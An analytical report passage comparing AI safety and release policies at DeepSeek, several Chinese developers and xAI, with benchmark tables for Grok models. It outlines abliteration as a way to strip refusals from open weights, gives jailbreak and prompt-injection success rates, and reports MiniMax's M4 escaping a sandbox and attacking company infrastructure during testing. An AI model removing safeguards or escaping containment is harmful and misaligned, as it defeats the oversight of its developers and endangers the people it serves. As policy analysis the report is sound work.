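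|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the ordinary assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading controlled-access models | Analyse the red lines, apply safeguards, finish the guardrail-free test, consider a phased release and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading controlled-access models | Show through the red-line analysis that a safety margin remains, record it internally and get the committee's approval |

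For its red-line analysis, DeepSeek uses version 2.0 of the framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab. 观察者网 counts five red lines across the four areas. DeepSeek uses the framework's three dimensions to judge how close a model is to each red line.

At L2 the company must prioritize safeguards that keep working after release. Filtering the training data is the obvious candidate. 程 reports that DeepSeek checks the sources of its training data and filters the text. It's unclear whether the filter removes material on weapons or only offensive and low-quality text, and the two would affect misuse very differently.

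DeepSeek also has to estimate the risk and record how severe and how likely the harm would be, how uncertain the estimate is, and why. The record must include the marginal contribution, presumably what this release would add to the help attackers can already get, and the cumulative contribution, presumably how that help builds up over many releases.

DeepSeek says it will not go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) says its options include pausing the release, switching to another version of the model and removing the dangerous ability. Unlike the December 2024 industry commitments, this rule states a circumstance in which DeepSeek would withhold a model.

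### One model with three different levels

Suppose DeepSeek has finished a new model and scored its dangerous ability in each area from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented, and the policy does not prescribe such a scale.

| Area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Leading controlled-access model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | 48 | 55 | 80 | L1 |
| Manipulation | 63 | 60 | 75 | L2 |
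| Cyberattacks | 84 | 62 | 82 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 41 | 58 | L1 |

People can already download a model that is more capable in chemistry and biology, so the ordinary assessment is enough for those areas. The model's manipulation score is just above that of the best open model, so the red-line analysis and the other L2 conditions also apply. The model is slightly more capable at cyberattacks than any model available through a controlled interface.

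A developer cannot publish only the harmless parts of a model's weights, so the strictest result applies to the whole model. Despite this model's low score in biology, DeepSeek may not publish it unless the company finds and records a safety margin below the red line for cyberattacks. The policy grades each area separately because a single overall grade would hide this problem. The new model's average score is about 56, between the open-weight average of 54.5 and the controlled-access average of about 74, so its overall grade would have been L2.

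DeepSeek could still offer the model through its website and API if it decided that filters and monitoring made the risk acceptable there. It could also try to reduce the model's cyber ability. If a modified version scored 58 for cyberattacks, it would be L1 in that area but would still need to meet the L2 conditions for manipulation. DeepSeek would then have to check that users could not easily restore the cyber ability it had removed.

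The L3 rating determines how much scrutiny a model receives, but its release depends on the red-line analysis. If the judgement is that a criminal group would need much more than the model to carry out a disastrous attack, DeepSeek could record the margin, obtain the committee's approval and publish the weights, even if the model is better at hacking than any rival's hosted model.

### Levels that move with the competition

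Because the levels are relative, a model's level can change when other models are released or improved. For example, a rival might publish an open-weight model that scores 86 for cyberattacks after the best controlled-access model has advanced to 90. DeepSeek's model, still at 84, would drop from L3 to L1 because it would be weaker than a model anyone can download. The policy would then no longer require a recorded safety margin or a red-line analysis.

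A sensible argument for this is that once attackers can download the stronger model, withholding the weaker one protects few people and deprives researchers and businesses of it. A fixed threshold could lead a careful developer to hold back a model even after its abilities had become common.

But the argument assumes that the two models are interchangeable for an attacker, and they may not be. The rival's model could be too large for most people to run, or its developer could have filtered the training data so thoroughly that restoring the missing knowledge takes months. Two sources are also harder for hosting sites to suppress than one. DeepSeek's estimate of cumulative contribution could account for some of these differences if the company takes it seriously for L1 models.

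The larger problem is that the least cautious developer sets the standard for everyone who uses this rule. If one company publishes a model that has crossed a red line, slightly weaker models from other companies become L1, even if they have crossed it too. DeepSeek's general promise to stop when the remaining risk is unacceptable would still apply, but the red-line analysis, the part of the policy designed to detect such a case, would not be required.

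Progress among controlled-access models has a milder effect. If the leading one improves from 82 to 90 and the open-weight models don't improve, DeepSeek's model drops from L3 to L2. It still needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval, but the rule against publishing without a recorded margin no longer applies. If the field advances quickly, a model rated L2 next year could be more dangerous than one rated L3 this year.

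Measurement error could push a model's level in the other direction. DeepSeek can test a competitor's closed model only through the competitor's service, where refusals and filters may block questions about pathogens. If they do and DeepSeek doesn't allow for it, the competitor's model will look less capable than it is, and DeepSeek's own model will reach L3 too soon. That error would favour caution, but it would also make the levels depend partly on how strict other companies' filters are.

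### Who decides, and what outsiders would learn

An AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee supervises the policy and must approve any open-weight release at L2 or above. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes a committee of at least seven people, with a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee receives risk assessments and reports of serious incidents, and may invite outside experts.

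The policy separates the teams that evaluate models from those that manage releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). This should make it harder for a product manager to pressure an evaluator. But the committee that receives the results includes people from the model and product teams, and nobody from outside has a guaranteed seat. 刘 doubts whether companies will enforce their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests, and DeepSeek's committee offers little independent protection against such a failure.

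DeepSeek has to record a safety margin but has set no minimum size for it, and it relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. ChinaTechNews adds that the company does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the margin for the most capable models. Experts could disagree about whether the same test results show a sufficient margin, and outsiders might not see the reasoning behind DeepSeek's decision. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how close a model is to enabling an attack could help an attacker. DeepSeek could show the full analysis to an independent evaluator and publish the evaluator's conclusion.

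What outsiders should get is a better model card, the document that accompanies a release. DeepSeek promises one for every general-purpose model and a technical report where appropriate. 程 says that the published material must cover:

- the model's name, version, release date and provider
- its architecture, its size, the kinds of input it handles and how much text it can take in at once
- the channels through which people can get it and the licence terms
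- intended uses and known limits
- the training data, and how DeepSeek handled personal information in it
- a statement that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, with the risk areas covered, a summary of the results (including those from outside evaluators), the main conclusions and the reasons for releasing it.

The last item matters most for misuse. If DeepSeek publishes a model without that statement, anyone can see that it has broken its own rule. The statement can still be too vague to be useful, as the disclosures under the industry commitments were. Outside researchers could repeat part of the comparison if the card gave the model's level in each area and named the reference models. If it only declared the risk acceptable, they could check no more than they could with R1.

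The policy also requires DeepSeek to monitor its models after release. The company says it will assess models during training, at deployment and at major updates, follow public reports and research about models it has released, and accept reports of problems through a published contact channel. But if someone finds a problem in weights it has already published, DeepSeek can do little more than warn people and improve the next version.

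### DeepSeek's case for open weights

The document opens by reaffirming that DeepSeek will keep publishing weights. Its stated aim is to manage the risks while preserving the benefits, and it does not treat openness as a risk in itself. ChinaTechNews describes the central question as which channel and conditions suit each model, rather than whether models should be open or closed.

DeepSeek says open weights speed up academic research and economic innovation, and let outsiders inspect a model and check its developer's statements about it. It adds that organisations can keep their data on their own machines by running a model there, and that security teams can adapt the model to defend their systems. It also says a world with many independently run models is less exposed to the failure of a single provider.

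These are substantial benefits, and R1 gives some support to the argument about inspection, because outsiders could study its weaknesses directly. The case for publishing weights is strongest at L1, where the research value is high and an attacker gains little. It is weaker at L3, because the users who benefit have other options. A hospital can keep its patients' data on its own computers with last year's model, and a security team could get a more capable one through a vetted programme, so neither needs L3 weights to be released to everyone at once. The policy seems to accept this, since it makes publication the exception at that level.

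Its treatment of terms is less convincing. 程 reports that the licence and acceptable-use terms are meant to cover all four kinds of harm. But DeepSeek has released most of its open models under the MIT licence, which in its standard form lets people use the software for any purpose. To prohibit weapons work, the company would have to change the licence or attach separate terms. Either could give it grounds to act against a business that openly misused a model, but an anonymous attacker with a downloaded copy would ignore such restrictions. Preventing catastrophic misuse therefore depends almost entirely on which channel the company uses to release a model.

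## Did other Chinese developers change how they release models?

DeepSeek's policy set rules for its future releases. In the last months of 2026, four other Chinese developers each changed how they trained or released a particular model, three of them before DeepSeek published its policy. Most of the changes concerned cyberattacks.

| Developer and model | Announced (2026) | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons | Weights |
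|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October | Removed cyber data from training | No measure reported | Promised by 4 November |
| Tencent, Hy4 | 4 November | Kept only "defensive" security data | Tested whether the model could help with harmful experiments | Promised within days |
| Alibaba, Qwen4-Max | 16 November | Removed data meant to build attack skills | Added safety training | Closed |
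| MiniMax, M4 | By 8 December | Restricted some abilities in the public version, presumably including these | No measure reported | Possibly delayed |

### Leaving hacking out of the training

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, acted first. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), it removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement-learning environments, while keeping general coding skills. These environments are practice tasks, such as repairing a program, and training strengthens whatever led the model to succeed at them. A model can learn to break into systems by practising on them, so filtering the text alone would leave another way to learn the skill.

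Moonshot tested the effect by comparing the model with a similar version that lacked these measures. On the company's own benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment, the unfiltered version scored 90.5 per cent and the filtered one 81.0. The filter lowered the score by about a tenth and doubled the shortfall from a perfect score, but an attacker with many possible targets might hardly notice the difference.

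The filtered model also outperformed its predecessor. Moonshot had already published the weights of Kimi K3, although TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that government testers had found the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Moonshot's filter slowed the growth in what people could do with a downloaded Kimi model but did not reverse it.

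The company said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, this aim would still allow the company to release a downloadable model that matches the best hosted model at hacking but lacks the hosted service's guardrails. DeepSeek's policy would put such a model at its strictest level, L3.

Tencent was more specific about what it removed. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) lists exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a flaw), reverse engineering, and penetration testing (trying to break into a system with the owner's permission). Attack and defence are hard to separate in this list, because security teams reverse-engineer malware to understand it and defenders buy penetration testing. Tencent still trained Hy4 to find vulnerabilities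 and help fix them, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), but attackers also need to find them.

Tencent's evidence was a summary of its own tests. InternetUA reports that its specialists found no sign that Hy4 increased the risk of hacking, and concluded that the model could not make harmful biological experiments substantially easier. Tencent promised a fuller safety report with the weights. It said in its launch announcement (2026) that it planned to release the weights and system cards "in the coming days", but on 15 November Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026) still listed the date as unknown. Without the report, outsiders couldn't tell whether the testers had tried to fine-tune the model for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

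An earlier release may also have made the filter less effective. On 28 August, Tencent published Hy4 preview, an early version with 770 billion parameters. If Tencent trained the preview without the filter, people can still download a fairly recent model that received the offensive training Tencent left out of the final version.

Tencent's chief AI scientist, Vinces Yao Shunyu, has argued for a middle course between open and closed models, which he says would let more people use AI for defence. According to Techkoll, he gave the example of an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He said that closed American models, including Claude, refused to analyse the attackers' commands, so the platform used GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, to interpret its logs. The example shows that strict refusals can hinder defenders, but it also counts against Tencent's own filter, which removes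 some of the knowledge about attacks that a model needs to help investigate them. Yao also acknowledged that attack and defence are harder to tell apart in biology than in cybersecurity, and urged the industry to proceed carefully.

### Why a filter partly survives a download

Suppose two developers publish models with equal coding ability. One trained its model on everything, including exploits, and then trained it to refuse to write them. The other left exploits out of its training data. When a user asks for a working exploit, the first model refuses, while the second tries but often produces code that fails. Users who remove the first model's refusals get competent exploits, but users of the second model have to teach it to write them.

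Besides fine-tuning, users can remove refusals with a technique called abliteration. They compare a model's internal activity on requests it refuses and requests it answers, find the pattern that distinguishes the two, and edit the weights to suppress it. The model then answers far more of the requests it used to refuse, with no new training on the subject.

A test of political censorship in one of Alibaba's open models suggests how large an effect editing weights can have. Interpretic AI, a company that publishes modified models, asked Qwen3.8-27B 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese, and another language model classified 98 of the answers (86.7 per cent) as censored. After what Interpretic called a "targeted weight edit", that number fell to four (3.5 per cent). anoni.net's *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026) reports these figures but notes that Interpretic released no paper or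 code and that anoni.net had found no independent replication by 1 November. An uncensored answer can also be wrong. The test did not cover weapons, but developers also train models to refuse questions about those, so such refusals may be similarly easy to remove.

Filtering has a different weakness. Hacking is largely applied programming, so a model that can repair a memory error has learned much of what it needs to exploit one. This probably explains why Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored 81 per cent after Moonshot removed its cyber data. Users can also put the missing material back, because exploit code is available on public websites.

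Filtering should work better for biological weapons than for hacking, because a model can work out an exploit from programming knowledge more easily than it can work out the details of handling a particular pathogen from general skill. But the clearest evidence from these companies that a filter had an effect was for hacking.

### Restricting who gets the model

Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed. Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that the company also removed training data aimed at building attack skills, but kept data for defensive tasks such as finding and fixing software flaws. It added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Users can't modify closed weights, so Qwen4-Max may be the best protected of the four models, but its launch coverage included no comparison like Moonshot's to show how much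 the filtering or safety training achieved.

Alibaba may have kept the weights closed for reasons other than safety. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that the company had already withheld the weights of that model and other top Qwen models since late 2025. In August 2026, however, it offered the weights of Qwen3.8-Max under a custom licence. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, from the same publisher, Alibaba had not yet published a technical report or model card for that model. The reversal suggests that its reasons could be commercial, since Alibaba earns more when customers have to use its own service. Closed weights make misuse harder whatever the motive, but Alibaba could open them again if its commercial interests changed.

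Alibaba also has a general statement of principles, *Model Governance*, which describes safety work at every stage from design to deployment and prohibits harmful uses of Qwen. It is a public commitment but provides no evidence about the safeguards on any particular model.

MiniMax reported the most alarming test results, which came from training and evaluating M4, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that M4 broke modern cryptographic schemes that had passed peer review and had no publicly reported breaks. The model also found and patched many severe, previously unknown flaws in open-source software. It chained vulnerabilities to escape from a sandbox, gain higher privileges on an outside machine and attack MiniMax's infrastructure.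 The company responded by strengthening its internal security.

MiniMax then restricted some of M4's abilities in the public version and said it would provide them separately to a limited set of "compliant domestic research institutions". This approach is closer to the leading developers' practice of offering a dangerous ability to selected users first. The restriction also followed from a capability evaluation, as a safety framework is supposed to ensure.

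However, the evaluation that shows why M4 needed restrictions doesn't show whether they work. Ma doesn't specify which abilities MiniMax restricted or how, so it's unclear whether users could undo the restrictions after downloading the model. Testers could check by trying to restore the missing abilities in the public version and comparing the result with the version that the research institutions receive. Ma names MiniMax among companies taking a more cautious approach that includes delaying the release of weights, and a delay would give MiniMax time for such a test.

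### One published result for every 28 models

These companies had rarely published safety results before the autumn of 2026. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises the findings from a Reuters report.

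| What SemiAnalysis found | Models | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch (included in the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The other 13 models presumably had some kind of safety disclosure, but SemiAnalysis could not match any results to them individually. For 22 of the 31 models with results, the results appeared only after launch, as happened with R1.

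The total covers about five years, so it could hide a recent improvement. Suppose the companies released 800 models before 2026 and published results for 10 of them, then released 57 in 2026 and published results for 21. The total would still be 31 out of 857, but the rate would have risen from about 1 per cent to 37 per cent. A constant rate could also produce that total. Yearly figures would distinguish the two cases, and figures for each company would show whether one or two developers account for most of the 31.

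Counting every release equally also makes the companies look less careful than they may have been. Developers often release a large model together with smaller or specialised versions. If a developer publishes results only for the most capable of ten models, its rate is 10 per cent, even though it tested the one most likely to be dangerous. Many models from 2021 and 2022 were too weak to help an attacker much. But variants can't always be ignored, because further training can weaken a model's refusals.

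In other ways the count may be too generous. A published result for bias or offensive language counts as a safety result, but it doesn't measure whether a model would help with a pathogen or a cyberattack. The figures also cover only Chinese companies, so they can't show how far those companies were behind Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. That would require counting the three American companies' models, including minor versions, by the same rules.

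The researchers looked for published test results, but companies may have run tests privately, as DeepSeek reportedly did. The count is therefore strong evidence that outsiders rarely had test results when a model came out, but weak evidence about how often developers tested. It also ended more than five weeks before Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it is a baseline for the later changes, not a measure of them. A new count of each company's most capable models since October would be more informative, particularly if it recorded whether the tests covered biological and cyber misuse.

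### Five companies out of nine

By 8 December 2026, five of the nine developers in SemiAnalysis's count had announced a specific measure for a new model or, in DeepSeek's case, rules for future ones. The other four were ByteDance, Baidu, Z.ai and StepFun. Ma's article names the same five but not the other four. Global Times presents tighter release rules as a sign of Chinese companies' responsibility, so it had good reason to mention any similar announcement from the others. The omission is mild evidence that they had made none, though they could have changed their practice without publicity. Z.ai had helped write guidance for developers of open-weight models, which is a sign of interest but not a safeguard on a GLM model.

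Signing the December 2024 industry commitments was a poor predictor of which developers would act. Moonshot was not among the 22 signatories that CAICT counted in January 2026, but it was the first of the five to announce a measure and provided the clearest evidence of its effect. Baidu, ByteDance and Z.ai had signed in the first round.

The developers that did act have limited influence over what attackers can download. Kimi K3 and Hy4 preview are already public, and any of the nine companies could publish a stronger model without a filter.

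## How did xAI's rules change, and did its practice follow?

xAI has an easier task than the Chinese developers that publish their weights. It offers its main Grok models through apps and a programming interface, so it can still filter requests and close accounts after a release. Between February 2025 and June 2026 it wrote two drafts and three finished versions of a safety framework. SpaceX absorbed the company during that time, and it now also trades as SpaceXAI.

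| | Drafts, February 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 30 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons | The same | The same | The same, plus harmful manipulation |
| Scale of harm in focus | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | The same | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | No figure |
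| Numerical limit on misuse | "X%", with examples | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry requests | The same | None stated |
| Safeguards named | Refusal training, circuit breakers, filters | Refusal training, system prompts, filters | The same, plus real-time monitoring | The same as December |
| In an emergency | xAI "would" act | xAI "may" act | xAI "may" act | xAI "will" investigate and "may" close accounts or shut a system down |

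### A draft that did not cover Grok 4

xAI published its first draft in the month of the Paris summit, the deadline for the Seoul signatories. It listed six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, but where the limits should have been, it had "X%" and an example. The examples were strict. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which poses practical laboratory problems, the suggested limit was 15 per cent. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent, and the best language models of January 2025 scored 35.4. A model that good would have needed safeguards that cut its score by more than half.

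A nearly identical second draft added an exception that would let Grok answer a dangerous request if the information was easy to find, for instance through an internet search.

In both drafts, xAI promised an updated version within three months. That period ended in May 2025, and xAI published the next version on 20 August, about three months late.

xAI released Grok 4 in between. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, notes that the model came out in July without a system card, the safety report that is standard in the industry. This did not break the draft, because xAI had limited the draft to future models "not currently in development". A training disclosure that xAI (2025) attached to its December framework dates the start of Grok 4's training to about September 2024. The draft therefore placed no limits on the most capable model that xAI released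 that summer.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared about six weeks after the model, on the same day as the finished framework. With its safeguards removed, the version of Grok 4 that xAI sells to developers scored 60 per cent on the virology test, nearly three times the experts' average. It scored 47 per cent on BioLP-bench, in which a model has to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol, and human experts averaged 38.4. xAI called biology the area of highest concern. It also acknowledged that earlier versions of Grok had been willing to help with serious crimes.

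By the time of the card, xAI was running filters on all its products to block help with biological and chemical weapons. The card doesn't report how often these filters failed or whether they were already running in July. Either xAI had the filters then and didn't tell the public, or it spent weeks selling a model with weaker protection, even though that model outscored virologists on a test of practical virology.

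### One restricted request in twenty

In its Risk Management Framework of 20 August, xAI (2025) replaced the placeholders for misuse with a single limit. It first identified five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon at which Grok should not give detailed help:

- **Planning:** coming up with ideas for making a pathogen or chemical weapon.
- **Circumvention:** getting round controls on restricted supplies and equipment.
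- **Materials:** acquiring or producing listed pathogens and chemicals.
- **Theory:** understanding how to alter traits such as how easily a pathogen spreads.
- **Methods:** carrying out particular laboratory procedures on pathogens that infect animals.

xAI chose these steps with specialists from several organisations, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, the research institute RAND and the American standards agency NIST. Its filters look for these narrow topics in users' conversations and return a short refusal when they find one. With SecureBio, xAI also wrote a set of harmless and restricted questions. To be acceptable for deployment, a system has to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones.

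This limit applies to how well the safeguards work, but a persistent user could still get an answer from a system that answers just under 1 in 20 restricted requests. If a system answered each request with a probability of 5 per cent, independently of the others, someone who tried 20 requests would have a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Real attempts aren't independent, because a system that refuses one wording will often refuse the next, so the true figure could be much lower. The limit is also an average, so a system that answered 49 of 1,000 restricted questions would pass even if all 49 concerned the same critical step. xAI did not specify whether the questions included jailbreaks.

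xAI set no limit of this kind for cyberattacks, and it dropped the two limits for cyber tests that had been in its draft. It relied on training and instructing Grok to refuse, because outside testers had found that its models were still worse than human professionals at attacks that chain many exploits together.

Other wording became weaker too. In the drafts, xAI "would immediately notify and cooperate with" the police if it learned of an imminent threat. Under the August text, it "may" do so if it decides this is warranted. xAI made the same change to its commitments to close the accounts involved, shut down a dangerous system and review what went wrong afterwards. The August text also has no equivalent to the drafts' promise to have qualified outsiders attack Grok's safeguards. The August rules would allow xAI to do nothing in an emergency, so they are of little use for holding it to account.

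### A firmer release rule without a number

The December version, which xAI wrote to comply with a new California law, kept the 1-in-20 limit and the optional emergency steps. It adopted the law's lower figure for catastrophic harm and required periodic audits by xAI's "risk owners", the people responsible for particular dangers. xAI repeated that its models remained below the level of a human professional at cyberattacks.

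Six months later, in its June 2026 revision, xAI (2026) dropped that reassurance and acknowledged that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help with reconnaissance, writing exploits and planning operations. It made cyber offence a core risk and described defences against it: training Grok to refuse, testing it with public and private jailbreaks, filtering requests and monitoring use.

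The June version also has the strongest release rule of the series. xAI "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if it judges the model's risks acceptable, and it must make that assessment before a public release. This fills a gap, since METR had found no conditions for stopping development or deployment in the 2025 draft. The June text omits an exception in the August and December versions that allowed xAI to release a model despite a bad benchmark result if it expected the benefits to outweigh the risk.

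The June framework drops the 1-in-20 limit and does not replace it with another number. xAI refers to thresholds, risk tiers and safety margins without publishing any of them. A hypothetical model that answered 8 of 100 restricted requests would fail under the December framework, and anyone who saw the result would know. xAI could decide either way under the June framework, and an outsider with the same result could not tell which decision the rules required.

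The emergency wording became partly firmer. xAI "will" investigate critical incidents and send reports to the authorities where the law requires them. It still "may" close accounts and shut down a system, and it removed the clause about notifying the police of an imminent threat.

### What the Grok 4.20 card reports

xAI published model cards more regularly after August 2025. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, describes a fixed instruction that reminds the model of the company's safety policy whenever a developer uses it, along with input filters. In November, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gave figures for the filters. They missed 3 per cent of restricted biology requests and none of the chemistry requests. When testers added a prompt injection, text meant to override the system's instructions, the filters missed 20 and 12 per cent.

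Those last two rates show that the filters were much weaker against an attacker than against someone asking plainly. Both rates are well above 1 in 20, but they don't show that Grok 4.1 broke the framework, because xAI's limit applied to answers and the model can still refuse a request that gets past the filter.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is the most detailed card from this period. It is dated 7 April, when the model was already available in xAI's apps. xAI tested the model's dangerous abilities before applying safeguards.

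| Ability tested | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP) | 87% | 91% | 61% |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments (VCT) | 55% | 54% | 22% |
| Troubleshooting laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 76% | 79% | 79% |
| Reading figures in biology papers (FigQA) | 29% | 66% | 77% |
| Planning genetic cloning (CloningScenarios) | 45% | 67% | 60% |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge (WMDP) | 83% | 90% | 43% |
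| Hazardous cyber knowledge (WMDP) | 79% | 91% | Not given |
| Hacking exercises (CyBench) | 43% | 53% | Not given |

Grok 4.20 matched or exceeded the human baseline in every biology and chemistry test except reading figures. xAI warns that these baselines probably underestimate specialists working on familiar problems. It responded to the results with filters for restricted biology and chemistry. xAI concluded that the model did not substantially increase the risk from hacking, because its CyBench score was no higher than those of the best existing models. DeepSeek's later policy uses a similar comparison with rivals, and both are open to the objection that a model can add to the danger without outscoring existing ones.

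The card's text also describes the model as worse than humans at cloning problems, but its table shows the opposite. The card gives Grok 4's virology score as 55 per cent, compared with 60 in the earlier card, without explaining the change.

The safeguard results were mixed. The figures below are for Grok 4 as developers used it, Grok 4.1 in reasoning mode, and Grok 4.20 running as a single agent.

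| What went wrong | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered a harmful request in chat | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Answered one after a user's jailbreak | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Carried out a malicious task as an agent (AgentHarm) | 14% | 14% | 30% |
| Followed an attacker's planted instructions (AgentDojo) | 2% | 5% | 33% |

In conversation, Grok 4.20 refused almost everything it should have. But when it worked as an agent, using tools to take a series of actions, it carried out malicious tasks such as fraud and cybercrime about twice as often as Grok 4. Attackers who hid instructions in the material it was working with succeeded in a third of attempts. xAI acknowledged that Grok 4.20 had become better at following a business's instructions, which made it more likely to comply when those instructions encouraged misuse.

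xAI left out the filter's miss rates, which it had published for Grok 4.1. The Grok 4.20 card says only that the filter stopped almost all "direct requests", so readers can't tell whether it had improved against disguised ones. xAI also didn't report whether the model met the 1-in-20 limit, which was still in force. Outside evaluators tested the safeguards on an early version, but the card neither names them nor gives their results on misuse. It has no score for BioLP-bench, one of the tests listed in the December framework, though the framework allowed xAI to change its tests.

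### Grok 4.5 and its successors

The next two cards came sooner after launch. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated six days later. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, the day of that model's launch. The company corrected some of the card's results five days later, including those for one cyber test.

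SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.5 refused 97.9 per cent of dangerous biology requests and 96.7 per cent of dangerous chemistry requests, and that Grok 4.6 refused all of them. The company used different questions from those behind the 1-in-20 limit. If they were equally hard, both models would have met the limit, so it is puzzling that the June framework dropped the numerical limit.

Resistance to jailbreaks improved on one measure and declined on another. The share of standard jailbreaks that worked fell from 0.73 per cent for Grok 4.5 to 0.04 per cent for Grok 4.6. On StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, the rate of disallowed answers rose from 1.5 to 3.9 per cent. The Grok 4.6 card also reports that attacks spread over long exchanges succeeded 1 per cent of the time. Neither model's card includes AgentHarm or AgentDojo, the two tests on which Grok 4.20 had done much worse than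 Grok 4, so the cards don't show whether SpaceXAI fixed that problem.

SpaceXAI also said that Grok 4.6's knowledge of dangerous biology was below the safety thresholds in its framework, but the published framework contains no such thresholds. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 per cent on the virology test, about three times the expert average and more than four times the example limit in the 2025 draft. The comparison with the draft is imperfect, because that limit seems to have applied to a model with its safeguards on. Even so, xAI had called biology its greatest concern when Grok 4 scored 60 per cent, and a year later SpaceXAI described a higher score as a sign of "limited actionable uplift".

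In August 2025 xAI also said it had filters on all its products. A year later SpaceXAI wrote that Grok 4.6 had them "on some deployment surfaces". This may mean that the company relies more on the model's own refusals, but it could also mean that some customers use Grok without a filter.

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September with further safeguards. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports the company's statement that the model set records on two tests of refusing dangerous requests, but gives no scores. One test covers biology, and the other, which SpaceXAI wrote itself, covers cybersecurity.

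### How much did the rules reduce the risk?

Soon after xAI published its August 2025 framework, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, argued that it would reduce risk very little. His criticism covered misuse, but he was more troubled by how xAI handled loss of control and security.

xAI's only numerical limit for loss of control was that a model should lie on fewer than half the questions in MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. Grok 4 had just lied on 43 per cent. A developer could easily meet that limit with a model it was unable to control. xAI also said its security standards were sufficient to stop a motivated non-state thief, but it offered no evidence.

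His overall verdict therefore does not cover the biology filters. The misuse rules had their own faults, including optional emergency steps and no limit for cyberattacks, but they were more specific than the rest of the framework. They listed the kinds of help to block and set a rate that a system could fail to meet.

xAI has more in its favour than DeepSeek. DeepSeek's policy relies on expert judgement and comparisons with rivals, whereas xAI had a fixed public limit for about ten months. xAI also deployed filters, published their miss rate under attack, and disclosed unflattering results, such as the 30 and 33 per cent for Grok 4.20. Its reporting became faster as well. Grok 4's card came out about six weeks after launch, Grok 4.5's six days after, and Grok 4.6's on the same day.

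### Where xAI moved closer to the leaders

xAI's promises already differed little from those of the leading developers. It had signed the Seoul commitments, as they had, but it delivered its finished framework six months after the deadline.

xAI moved closest in its published documents. In early 2025 it had an unfinished draft that exempted its current models. By August 2026 it had a framework with a condition for release and a model card available at launch. The removal of the numerical limit was a step back, because it took away the easiest way for an outsider to check a release decision.

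xAI also narrowed the gap in the safeguards it uses, most clearly for biological and chemical weapons. The August 2025 filters were a real addition to trained refusals. SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) describes further layers, including monitoring of sessions and accounts after release. Outsiders have only the company's word for how widely it applies these layers.

SpaceXAI's own model cards can't establish that it caught up with its rivals in measured resistance to misuse. The most favourable comparison comes from HackerBench, its own cyber test, on which Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9 per cent of harmful or dual-use requests, while three models from OpenAI and Anthropic complied with 22.8 to 35.7 per cent. But SpaceXAI decided which requests a model should refuse and, unlike its rivals, could tune its model to that judgement.

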